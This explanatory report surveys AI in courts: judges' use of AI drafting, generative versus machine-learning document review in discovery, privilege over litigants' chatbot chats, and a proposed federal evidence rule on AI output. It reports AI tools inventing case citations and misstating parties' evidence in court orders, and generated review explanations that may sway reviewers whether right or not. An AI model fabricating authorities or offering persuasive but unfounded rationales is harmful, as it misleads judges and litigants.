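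Judges have long had help writing their reasons. Law clerks draft many American opinions, and winning lawyers draft many orders. Sheehan himself accepts help from clerks and research assistants as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the text. If a judge may edit a clerk's draft, she could edit a model's draft on the same terms. But a clerk who has read the file and tried to write the opinion can tell the judge that it will not work, whereas a model asked to support a conclusion may simply support it. The argument for judges writing their own reasons is strongest when the judge is still unsure how to rule, and weak for an order that moves a hearing date.

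Most judges who use AI to help draft documents say they don't use it to decide cases. Federal judges are trying it for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). One Florida magistrate judge used it during a hearing to research a question that had come up. The time saved can go into the difficult parts of a case, and litigants may get their rulings sooner.

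However, Wingate's clerk was using Perplexity for this sort of routine work. Summarising a docket takes little legal judgment, but the summary misstated who the parties were and what evidence they had filed. Review should catch such errors, since the facts are in the court's file, but it missed the invented case in Wingate's corrected order, and the Indian appeal tribunal missed six false citations.

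Neals prefers a ban. A judge can review AI-generated text with special care only if he knows it is there, and a rule that forbids it is easy for interns to understand. But the intern in the CorMedix case broke two such rules. Writing the ban down removes an excuse but doesn't make violations easier to detect, and staff who use AI anyway have a reason to hide it.

The scope of a ban is also hard to define. Neals exempts research tools with built-in AI because his staff cannot avoid them, and the citation checker his chambers uses contains AI too. The judges and professors interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) thought courts had more to gain from embracing the technology.

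Wingate's rule about printed copies works whether or not a judge allows AI or anyone admits to using it. A clerk who has to print each case from Westlaw will notice when one does not exist. The rule would probably have exposed most of the false authorities in the Mississippi, Georgia, Quebec and Indian cases. It is less likely to catch a draft that misdescribes a real case, because someone has to read the printout to notice the error.

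### What judges are told, and what they do

The US federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to all judges and staff on July 31, 2025, eleven days after Wingate's first order. They did not publish it, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it in a letter to Grassley. The guidance cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases. It recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but it does not require disclosure.

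More than a year later, the interim guidance had not been replaced. Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the courts' AI task force, said in September 2026 that it had prepared 30 recommendations and that more guidance could follow within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, and that the National Center for State Courts knew of no state that required judges to train in using AI.

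Since late 2025, California has required its courts to adopt a policy on generative AI unless they ban it altogether. The policy must cover court staff, and judges when they are doing work other than deciding cases. California has only an advisory standard for judges' use of generative AI in deciding cases.

The Canadian Judicial Council told judges in 2024 that they may not delegate their decision-making authority to anyone, including a computer program. Sheehan read this as a ban on having AI draft a judgment, but the passage he quoted mentions only the power to decide. It therefore forbids machine drafting only if writing the reasons is part of deciding.

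India's Supreme Court published draft regulations about a month before its July judgment. They would apply to courts and tribunals and require people to verify AI output before using it. Courts would also have to keep registers of AI use and a database of incidents. With such a register, the Supreme Court might have been able to say who had found the six false citations.

Parties who do not know whether a judge used AI can still check the ruling for hallucinations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advises parties to do this with any decision against them, since it costs less than an appeal. That is good advice for a litigant whose lawyer has Westlaw, but many self-represented litigants don't have access to it.

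Most of the federal judges who answered a survey published in March 2026 had used AI for court work. Researchers at Northwestern University and a federal judge in Texas conducted the survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, 2026). They concluded that AI was present in chambers but not yet a routine part of most judges' decision-making, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*.

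Thomsen reports in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* that roughly a third of the federal judges studied allowed AI in their chambers and nearly a quarter had no official policy. About 61 percent had not been offered training or did not know whether they had been. Of those offered it, 74 percent attended, so judges seem to lack courses rather than interest.

The survey probably understates AI use in chambers, because judges can report only the use they know about. If someone had asked Neals in June 2025 whether his staff used ChatGPT for legal research, he would presumably have said no.

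## How does machine review decide which documents reach a court?

In discovery, each side of a lawsuit must give the other its relevant documents, and the side that holds the documents does the searching. Software has helped with this for years, and language models now do some of it. They mostly label documents that people wrote long before the lawsuit, so the main danger is that the software mislabels a real document and nobody involved in the case ever reads it, not that it invents text. This error is harder to catch than a false citation, because a lawyer can look up a case that a judge has cited but not an e-mail that the other side never handed over.

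### Why people cannot read everything

Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can ask for documents that are relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case, and not privileged, as confidential exchanges between lawyer and client are. A request is proportional if the likely benefit of the search justifies its cost, given the money at stake and the importance of the issues. Lawyers call a document that matches a request "responsive", which here means much the same as relevant.

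In 1972 a federal judge called it "mind-boggling" that IBM might have to hand over 17 million pages weighing 87 tons. Companies now routinely hold more than that in e-mail and chat messages. A reviewer who reads 40 documents an hour would need 25,000 hours, or about twelve working years, to read a million. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, cite a Kansas case in which handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700, and a 2012 survey in which review made up about 73 percent of companies' spending on producing electronic documents. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, but the savings they describe are why courts accepted such software.

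### From collection to production

*Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust suit by subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service, shows the usual steps in machine review. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* gives the details.

1. **Collection.** The parties agreed on 19 custodians, the people whose files LinkedIn would search. Two of them alone had about 800 gigabytes.
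2. **Search terms.** LinkedIn wrote 25 search strings, and documents that matched none of them dropped out.
3. **Classification.** Relativity aiR for Review, a tool built on a language model, labelled the documents in a target population of 204,444 as relevant or not.
4. **Sampling.** People read samples from each category to check the labels.
5. **Production.** Lawyers normally take out privileged documents and hand over the rest. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer signs the response, certifying that a reasonable inquiry supports it.

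Each step loses some relevant documents, and the losses compound. If the search terms keep 80 percent of the relevant documents and the classifier finds 88 percent of those, the other side gets about 70 percent. If the lawyers sample only the documents that the classifier rejected, they will not notice the 20 percent that the search terms removed.

### Three ways to classify a document

In the oldest method, people read every document that matches the search terms. Senior lawyers write a protocol, sometimes dozens of pages long, that explains what counts as relevant, and a team of junior or contract lawyers applies it in a first-level review.

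Technology-assisted review (TAR) learns from reviewers' decisions. In the older version, TAR 1, lawyers label a training set of documents as relevant or not, and the software looks for the language that separates the two groups. The lawyers also label a control set, which the software does not learn from, and compare the software's predictions with their own labels. If too many differ, they label more training documents and test again. Once the predictions are good enough, the software scores every other document and people review only those with high scores.

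In TAR 2, or continuous active learning, the software learns from reviewers' decisions throughout the review, with no separate training stage. It keeps re-ranking the unread documents, usually putting those most likely to be relevant next. Relevant documents become rarer as the team works down the ranking, and the team stops when further reading is no longer worth the cost. In England, parties in the business courts must consider this kind of technology when they have more than 50,000 documents. Specialists quoted by PLC Magazine (2026) described continuous active learning as almost routine in large cases.

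Generative review replaces coded examples with written instructions. Omrani and colleagues (2024) observed in *Beyond the Bar* that a review protocol guides people much as a prompt guides a language model. They ran the first study of GPT-4 as a reviewer using such a protocol in a live case. A lawyer writes a prompt describing what is relevant, tries it on a sample, compares the labels with people's coding and revises the wording. The model then applies the final prompt to every document. The aiR tool also scores each document, cites the passages it relied on, explains the label and lists considerations that could reverse it.

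A TAR model copies its reviewers' mistakes because it learns only from their decisions. A generative tool does not need those decisions, but a badly worded prompt can make it repeat a mistake across the whole collection. TAR ranks documents on a continuous scale, so lawyers can stop reviewing at any point in the ranking, but a tool that sorts documents into a few categories gives them only a few places to stop.

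### Recall, precision and elusion

Lawyers judge a review by recall and precision, as researchers judge citation checkers, and by a third measure, the elusion rate:

- Recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents in the collection
- Precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents the review flagged as relevant
- Elusion rate = relevant documents among those set aside ÷ all documents set aside

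Suppose a review produces 70,000 relevant documents and sets aside 1,000,000, of which 3 percent are relevant (the elusion rate). It has missed 30,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 70,000 ÷ 100,000, or 70 percent. If another review sets aside the same number at the same elusion rate but produces only 10,000 relevant documents, its recall is 10,000 ÷ 40,000, or 25 percent.

A low elusion rate therefore does not show that a review was good. If 3 percent of a collection is relevant, a review that finds nothing has an elusion rate of 3 percent. The rate is still popular because lawyers only have to read a random sample of the rejected documents to measure it. To estimate recall, they must also know how many relevant documents the review found.

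The sample size depends on the margin of error. For 95 percent confidence and a margin of two percentage points, the standard formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02², or about 2,400 documents. A margin of five points needs only about 385. The formula assumes the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant, so a sample of 2,400 is more precise when the true rate is low. An estimate of 3 percent would be accurate to about 0.7 points. In the example with 70,000 relevant documents, this means the review missed between 23,000 and 37,000 documents, and its recall was between about 66 and 75 percent.

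No rule sets a minimum recall. Discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger says in her podcast episode *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that courts have generally treated 70 to 80 percent as defensible.

### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP published a direct comparison of generative review with an older process, using 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. The test was demanding because a document counted only if it contained evidence about compliance with federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, or about violation or reckless disregard of them. Merely mentioning opioids or sales was not enough.

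In the older process, 24 people reviewed documents that Relativity's active-learning software had ranked. In the other, a lawyer wrote prompts for aiR. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's labels and judged 73 relevant. Keeling, the firm's co-managing partner, led the study and summarises its findings in *Results Are In*, on Relativity's own blog. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

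| | aiR | Older process |
|---|---|---|
| Documents flagged, of 1,000 | 224 | 120 |
| Relevant documents found, of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Elusion rate | about 1% | about 3% |
| Human hours | 18 | 1,123 |

The difference in recall is too large to be sampling error. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 78 to 94 percent for aiR and from 52 to 75 percent for the older process. But aiR also flagged nearly twice as many documents, and more than 70 percent of them were irrelevant.

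Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the older team's quality check, a standard sample of the documents it had set aside, indicated that it had found 100 percent of the relevant material, when the true figure was 64 percent. The check missed the error because it could not detect relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. Those documents also went back into the software as examples of irrelevant material.

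Cameron also questions using the expert's judgments as the standard. The expert re-reviewed 151 documents that he had rejected and aiR had flagged, this time with the tool's explanations, and changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. By his revised judgments, he had originally found only 73 of 83 relevant documents, about 88 percent. Keeling regards the ten as documents that a person missed and the tool caught. But no second expert judged whether the explanations were correct or merely persuasive, and nobody tested whether the tool's explanations could also lead the expert to reject documents he had marked relevant.

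### A reanalysis of the same data

Redgrave gave its data to Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman, researchers at the University of Waterloo who helped to develop continuous active learning. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026), they argue that the headline figures compare two different tasks. In the older process, a document counted as found only if the software identified it and a first-level reviewer agreed, whereas with aiR the software's label was final.

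When the reviewers' decisions are final in both processes, the older process finds 64 percent of the documents the expert considered relevant and aiR finds 59.5 percent. The reviewers had rejected 34 percent of the relevant documents, so no software could have got far above 64 percent. When the software's results are final in both, aiR finds 88 percent and the older software finds 97.2 percent. The older software had passed about 71 of the 73 relevant documents to the reviewers, who rejected about 24 of them.

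The 97.2 percent depended on the older software passing 34,409 of the 45,004 documents to reviewers, and only about one in eleven of those would have been relevant by the expert's standard. No party would want to hand over three quarters of its files to reach that figure, and Cormack and Grossman accept that doing so would probably be disproportionate.

Their other comparison is a stronger challenge to aiR. They trained a variant of continuous active learning on the first-level reviewers' decisions about 2,000 documents, then used it to classify the rest. It substantially matched aiR's results, and it could be set to stop at any point between high recall and high precision. After the documents were prepared, it ran in 8 seconds on ordinary hardware. At the Redgrave team's pace, coding 2,000 documents would take roughly 50 to 65 hours, which is more than the 18 hours spent on aiR but far less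 than 1,123 hours.

Cormack and Grossman also measured how far the expert and the first-level reviewers agreed. They used overlap, the number of documents both marked relevant divided by the number at least one marked relevant, and found it was 0.322. In the sample of 1,000 documents, they agreed that about 48 were relevant and disagreed on about 100 others. Earlier studies found overlaps of 0.158 to 0.350 between different professional reviewers, and of 0.602 to 0.806 when the same expert judged the same documents twice. A recall figure therefore partly measures how closely a review matches one person's idea of relevance.

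When only aiR's two strongest categories counted as relevant, its overlap with the expert was 0.421, higher than the reviewers'. Reaching 88 percent recall required counting its "marginal" category too, which lowered the overlap to 0.275.

Neither side is neutral, since Cormack and Grossman were testing their own methods and Relativity was promoting its own product. The evidence suggests that a good prompt can replace most of the labour of a managed review without losing accuracy, but it does not show that language models classify documents better than well-run older software. It also comes from one famous case. A language model may have learned a great deal about the opioid litigation in training, which would not help it with an obscure contract dispute. Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential, and Relativity declined to give Cormack and Grossman the figures they needed to work out what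 aiR would cost.

Keeling attributes the low precision partly to the fact that only 7.3 percent of the documents were relevant. Cormack and Grossman reply that in a 2009 evaluation, older tools reached precision of 67 to 88 percent on topics where at most 1.5 percent of the documents were relevant. Those topics may have been easier, because the Redgrave test depended on a fine legal distinction.

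All of these figures are for yes-or-no labels. As Cameron points out, lawyers also use these products to write summaries and chronologies, and there is no comparable test for those, because nobody has a correct chronology to check the output against.

### From Da Silva Moore to LinkedIn

An American court first approved TAR in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, wrote that TAR "should be seriously considered for use in large-data-volume cases". He expected lawyers to design a reasonable process with quality control, not to find every document. Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he wrote that it was settled law that courts would let a producing party use TAR if it wanted to. He also noted that courts were split on how much that party had to reveal about its process.

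At the beginning of 2026, no court had accepted generative AI for deciding which documents were relevant, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026). England's Competition Appeal Tribunal came close in *Gormsen v. Meta* (December 2025), where it declined either to require or to forbid AI-assisted review. It accepted the technology as an aid to human reviewers but doubted that it could handle such a complex case.

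The American ruling came in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* on June 30, 2026. The subscribers asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to stop LinkedIn from narrowing the collection with search terms, to make it run aiR on all 19 custodians' files, and to make it disclose elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the labels. She refused all three requests. The subscribers had objected to search terms in general without showing that any of the 25 strings was too narrow, and the full collection would have been several terabytes. She told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days.

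Beeler refused the figures for two reasons. First, the parties' agreed order on electronic documents required a party to disclose only that it was using TAR, and she considered aiR "a form of Technology Assisted Review". Second, the subscribers were seeking discovery on discovery, an inquiry into how the other side searched. Courts allow this only with evidence of a specific deficiency, and the subscribers had pointed only to the size of the target population.

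Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls this the first federal decision to accept a generative tool making the final decisions on relevance. But the subscribers never objected to that part of LinkedIn's plan, so Beeler did not have to decide whether it was reasonable. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, take her lack of special scrutiny as a sign that the technology has become ordinary. The ruling does not bind other judges, and a party with evidence against the tool could still challenge its use.

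The requirement to show a specific deficiency protects companies from endless disputes about method. But the elusion estimate is one of the best ways to find out whether relevant documents are missing, and the requesting party cannot get it without first showing that something is wrong. To show that, the party has to look for indirect evidence, such as a reply to an e-mail that nobody produced or a document that turns up in a third party's files, which is much harder than looking up a citation.

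### The Uber sample

Two days later another magistrate judge in the same district, Thomas Hixson, ordered more disclosure in *FTC v. Uber*. Uber had produced about 18,000 documents and said the work was a quarter finished. The Federal Trade Commission, which was suing Uber, inferred a total of about 72,000, which it considered far too low. Uber replied that its estimate left out Slack messages and that the total would be nearer 156,000.

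The parties also disagreed about why Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10 percent of documents as relevant. Uber said its search terms were broad, while the FTC suspected that the reviewers were too strict. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Hixson saw no way to settle this without data. He ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant in the first set used to train the software. He refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75 to 85 percent because Uber's production deadline was 11 days away.

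A sample of 300 rejected documents can reveal a serious problem. Suppose reviewers marked 100 of every 1,000 documents relevant, all correctly, but 5 percent of the 900 they rejected were also relevant. They would have missed 45 of the 145 relevant documents, for a recall of 69 percent. The FTC should find about 15 relevant documents in its sample.

Uber argued that the sample would reveal its lawyers' thinking and was therefore work product, material that lawyers prepare for a case and can usually keep from the other side. Hixson answered that the relevant documents would reveal that thinking just as well, so under Uber's theory no review would ever lead to handing over documents.

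Berman, Ghavi and colleagues suggest in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (2026) that the two rulings may differ because LinkedIn could rely on an agreed order that settled what it had to disclose. The requests also differed. The FTC had a particular suspicion and asked for a small set of documents that could test it, whereas LinkedIn's subscribers asked for performance figures without saying what they thought had gone wrong.

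### The Cerebras protocol

In *James v. Cerebras* the parties agreed to far more disclosure than either judge had ordered. Authors are suing Cerebras, a chip company, for allegedly using pirated books to train its language models. On July 7, 2026, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman approved a protocol that the two sides had negotiated. It has separate rules for TAR and for AI review, and a party that uses AI to classify documents must:

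- name the model, its version and where it runs;
- explain how it narrowed the collection first, and which types of file the AI did not review;
- disclose every prompt, and send marked-up changes within three business days;
- keep logs of how the prompts changed;
- have people confirm decisions about privilege;
- sample the documents that the AI rejected, at 95 percent confidence with a margin of two percentage points;
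- discuss and correct the process if the elusion rate exceeds 3 percent.

The sampling terms may reflect an earlier dispute before the same judge. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), according to the law firm Sidley, the plaintiffs wanted 98 percent confidence with a two-point margin of error, and the defendants wanted 95 percent with a five-point margin. The two sides also disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion. The *Cerebras* protocol uses the defendants' confidence level and the plaintiffs' margin.

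Twigger considers the 3 percent limit aggressive, but how strict it is depends on how common relevant documents are. In the Redgrave study, the older process would have narrowly met the limit while missing 26 of the expert's 73 documents. In the 2009 evaluation, only 0.6 percent of the collection was relevant to a typical topic, so a review that found nothing would have passed easily. The *Cerebras* parties must also report recall and precision, which would reveal such a failure, but they have to correct it only if the elusion rate is over the limit. It would have been better to require correction when recall fell below a minimum.

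### Should the other side see the prompts?

A prompt for generative review contains a lawyer's own account of what matters in the case. Berman and colleagues compare the prompt to the protocol that lawyers write for human reviewers, which courts generally treat as work product, and advise lawyers to label prompts as work product too. Courts have protected some litigants' own chats with AI tools on similar grounds. Hixson's answer to Uber does not settle whether prompts are protected, because it concerned ordinary business documents, not anything the lawyers had written. Lawyers who expect their opponents to read every draft of a prompt may test fewer versions, which could make the review worse.

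The case for disclosure is that the prompt now defines relevance, as coded examples used to. Parties using trained software sometimes exchange the training documents, so each can see what the other is calling relevant. LinkedIn had no training set to exchange, so if its prompt defined relevance too narrowly, the subscribers would have no direct way to find out. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) treats this as a reason to ask whether generative review is a kind of TAR. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) argues that the technology is different but the workflow is the same, since in both cases lawyers define the scope, classify the documents and validate the result.

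Much of this disagreement would matter less if the requesting party could see a sample of the documents the tool rejected. Even an expert cannot reliably predict from a prompt how a model will label a particular e-mail, but 300 rejected documents would show what it did. The sample would expose a prompt that was too narrow without revealing the lawyers' wording. The producing party would have to hand over some irrelevant documents, which may be commercially sensitive, but a protective order can limit who reads them.

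Cerebras agreed to disclose its prompts. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* called this surprising, and Twigger said she would never have agreed to it. She notes that Cerebras's law firm also represents OpenAI in similar copyright cases, where OpenAI lost most of its discovery disputes, so the firm may have decided that agreeing would be cheaper than arguing each point before a judge. The protocol lets a party withhold a genuinely proprietary prompt, but the party must log the prompt and let opposing lawyers inspect it.

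Courts have not yet decided whether a party must also hand over the explanations that a tool like aiR writes for each label. The explanations could help the other side find mistakes quickly. However, a language model generates them, and the Redgrave expert's second look suggests that they can change a reader's mind whether or not they are right.

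## When can AI output be used as evidence?

Lawyers disagree about whether the other side may read the prompts they write for document review. Their clients now face a similar problem with their own chats, which are often more candid than a lawyer's prompts. Whether an opponent may read a chat is a separate question from whether a judge or jury may rely on what the AI wrote as proof. The answers can differ because a chat full of legal errors is worthless as a guide to the law but may show exactly what its user was planning.

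### Thirty-one documents made with Claude

Federal prosecutors in New York charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. In 2025, after a grand jury had subpoenaed him and he knew he was a target, Heppner used Claude to write reports on what he might argue in his defence. When FBI agents arrested him that November, they searched his home. His lawyers told the government that the seized material included about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, and argued that prosecutors had no right to read them.

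In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read the AI-generated documents at issue. He knew of no earlier decision on the question. Attorney-client privilege protects communications that are confidential, between a client and a lawyer, and made to get or give legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two parts of this test and perhaps all three.

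Claude is not a lawyer, and a discussion of legal issues between two non-lawyers is not privileged. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed it to train on users' inputs and Claude's outputs and to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff found it harder to decide whether the purpose of the chats was to get legal advice. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them, but they conceded that they had not told him to. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. He pointed out that Claude disclaims giving such advice; when prosecutors asked, it replied that it was not a lawyer.

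The point about the disclaimer is the weakest of the three, and the point about the missing lawyer is much stronger. A man who asks a chatbot to outline his defence wants legal advice, whatever the chatbot says about its qualifications. Some commentators had compared Claude to a cloud-based word processor, since a client can type a letter to a lawyer online without losing privilege. Rakoff answered that using such software is not privileged in itself. A client's letter is privileged because it goes to a lawyer, and Heppner did not write to a lawyer until he had finished with Claude. Sending the results to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers had told him, he had given up the privilege in that too.

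The lawyers also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that its purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner had made the documents on his own initiative, and his lawyers accepted that they affected the defense strategy but did not reflect it. The result might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude. Rakoff wrote that Claude might then arguably have worked like a trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent, as an accountant sometimes does.

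### A third party or a tool?

On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his ruling from the bench, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, Anthony Patti, ruled on a similar request in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company wanted everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Patti refused the request because he considered her ChatGPT material work product. He wrote that generative AI programs are "tools, not persons", so using one did not mean she had shared her work with someone else.

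Whether an AI is a third party or a tool matters a great deal for attorney-client privilege, because a client can lose that privilege by sharing the communication with almost anyone. It matters much less for work product, because a litigant generally loses that protection only by giving the material to an opponent or sharing it in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Warner did not give material to an opponent by typing it into ChatGPT, even if doing so counts as sharing it with OpenAI.

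The main disagreement about work product is over who must have prepared the material. In civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers documents prepared for litigation "by or for another party or its representative", which on its face includes a party's own notes. That rule did not govern Heppner's criminal case, and Rakoff relied instead on appeals court decisions about the doctrine's purpose. But he also rejected *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 civil ruling that protected a plaintiff's own communications, so he may well have meant his reasoning to apply to civil cases too.

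Warner's chats might have been protected even under Rakoff's reasoning, since a self-represented litigant does the work a lawyer would otherwise do. The two approaches conflict most clearly when a civil litigant has a lawyer but consults a chatbot without the lawyer's knowledge. The text of the civil rule protects those chats, though they would be unprotected under Rakoff's account of the rule's purpose. The text is the better guide in civil cases, because the drafters could have limited the protection to lawyers and did not.

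In *Morgan v. V2X*, in March 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado agreed with Patti and protected a self-represented litigant's work with AI. She still made him name the tool he had used, because V2X had given him confidential documents in the case and wanted to know where they had gone. Prompts that lawyers write themselves have had stronger protection since 2024, when a federal judge in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* treated the prompts the plaintiffs' lawyers had used to test ChatGPT as opinion work product, the most strongly protected kind.

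None of these rulings protects someone who asks a chatbot about a problem before any lawsuit is expected. Work-product protection covers only material prepared for litigation, and there is no attorney-client privilege without a lawyer. A tenant who gives a chatbot a frank account of a quarrel with her landlord may have to hand it over if the dispute goes to court a year later.

### Samples of strangers' chats

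AI companies have also had to hand over chats from people uninvolved in the case. News publishers and authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, but it then proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. In *Heppner*, Rakoff cited Stein's ruling to support the point that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclose to a platform that keeps them.

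In a similar suit by music publishers over song lyrics, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered Anthropic in May 2025 to produce a sample of five million prompts and outputs. These samples have to be large because the outputs the plaintiffs are looking for may be rare. If a chatbot reproduced protected text in one conversation in a million, a sample of 20 million would contain about 20 examples and a sample of five million about five. A sample of 100,000 would have a 90 percent chance of containing none, and the company could say the problem did not exist.

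The privacy reasoning is less convincing than the statistics. Users choose to type into a chatbot, but few expect a newspaper's lawyers to read the conversation. Removing names and account details also leaves whatever users wrote about themselves. In practice, their protection comes from the court's order limiting who may see the sample and for what purpose.

### Why the hearsay rules fit badly

Hearsay is a statement someone made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker about what she saw, how well she remembers it, or whether she has a reason to lie. If a witness testifies that a neighbour told her the traffic light was red, the opposing lawyer can object and insist on hearing from the neighbour.

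The hearsay rule does not work for a model's output. The federal rules define a statement as a person's assertion, and a language model is not a person. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft the federal evidence rules, also reasons that the solution to hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A lawyer can type questions into a chatbot, but its explanation of an earlier answer is newly generated text, not a record of how it reached that answer.

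Hearsay rules still cover the human words inside a machine's output. If a model summarises an interview, a party offering the summary as proof has to show that the interviewee's statements are admissible under those rules and that the summary is accurate. A user's own prompts are usually easier to admit, because the hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statements when the opposing side offers them. Prosecutors could therefore try to use Heppner's prompts against him without relying on Claude's replies.

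### What an expert must show, and the gap

The committee thinks the reliability problems of AI output are closer to those of expert opinion. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must convince the judge of four things, each as more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony has sufficient facts or data behind it;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
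- the expert has applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

An expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion has to meet this test for the AI as well. *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a family trust, shows how an expert can fail, though New York has its own standard for expert evidence. A damages expert had checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot but could not recall what he had typed or explain how the program worked. The court asked Copilot on three different computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund would have become, and got three answers, from about $948,000 to just over $951,000. The differences were small, but a calculator would have given the same answer each time, and the expert could not account for the variation.

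Rule 702 covers expert testimony, which leaves a gap when a party offers AI output without an expert. The committee's example is a facial recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. A party can also file a certificate under Rule 902(13) that a record came from an electronic process, with no live witness, but the certificate establishes only that the record is authentic, not that it is reliable.

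### Rule 707, from draft to redraft

The committee responded by drafting a new Rule 707. It voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to seek comments on the draft, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, and the comment period ran from August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026. The published text would apply to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. It would require such evidence to meet the four requirements above, but would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments."

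In the agenda for its May meeting, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported more than 70 written comments on the rule. The minutes record 59 received by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

Members preferred a new version that answers several of the complaints. The redraft differs in four main ways:

- It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, and borrows its definition from a 2020 statute: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.
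- It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
- It requires reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond.
- It drops the exemption for simple instruments, which commenters had found vague.

According to the committee's explanatory note, a judge would usually consider factors such as whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it, what records it keeps, and whether someone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, but may admit it if an expert describes the system's training and shows that its error rate is low.

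A general-purpose chatbot would have trouble meeting these criteria. Suppose a party offered a model's opinion that one person wrote two anonymous letters. The party would need a study of how often the model gets this kind of question right with letters like these, not just general test scores. The developer might also have replaced the model since the party used it, which would prevent the other side from repeating the test. A court could ask for a study like the comparison of machine and human document review in the opioid case, which measured errors on one well-defined task.

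Under the redraft, the expert has to satisfy the judge, but the party could then show the output to the jury without calling the expert. The note suggests that opponents could discredit the output with outside data or the system's inconsistent answers, and that judges could warn jurors not to assume that a machine's answer is reliable. A warning is a weak substitute for cross-examination, so it would be better to make the expert available at trial whenever the other side asks.

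### Premature, overbroad or overdue?

Some commenters thought the rule premature because there was no problem yet to solve. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the U.S. Department of Justice called it "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist" and wrote that the existing rules already cover AI evidence. This objection has some merit. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that depend on specialised knowledge, so a judge could already exclude such testimony from someone who merely ran the AI tool.

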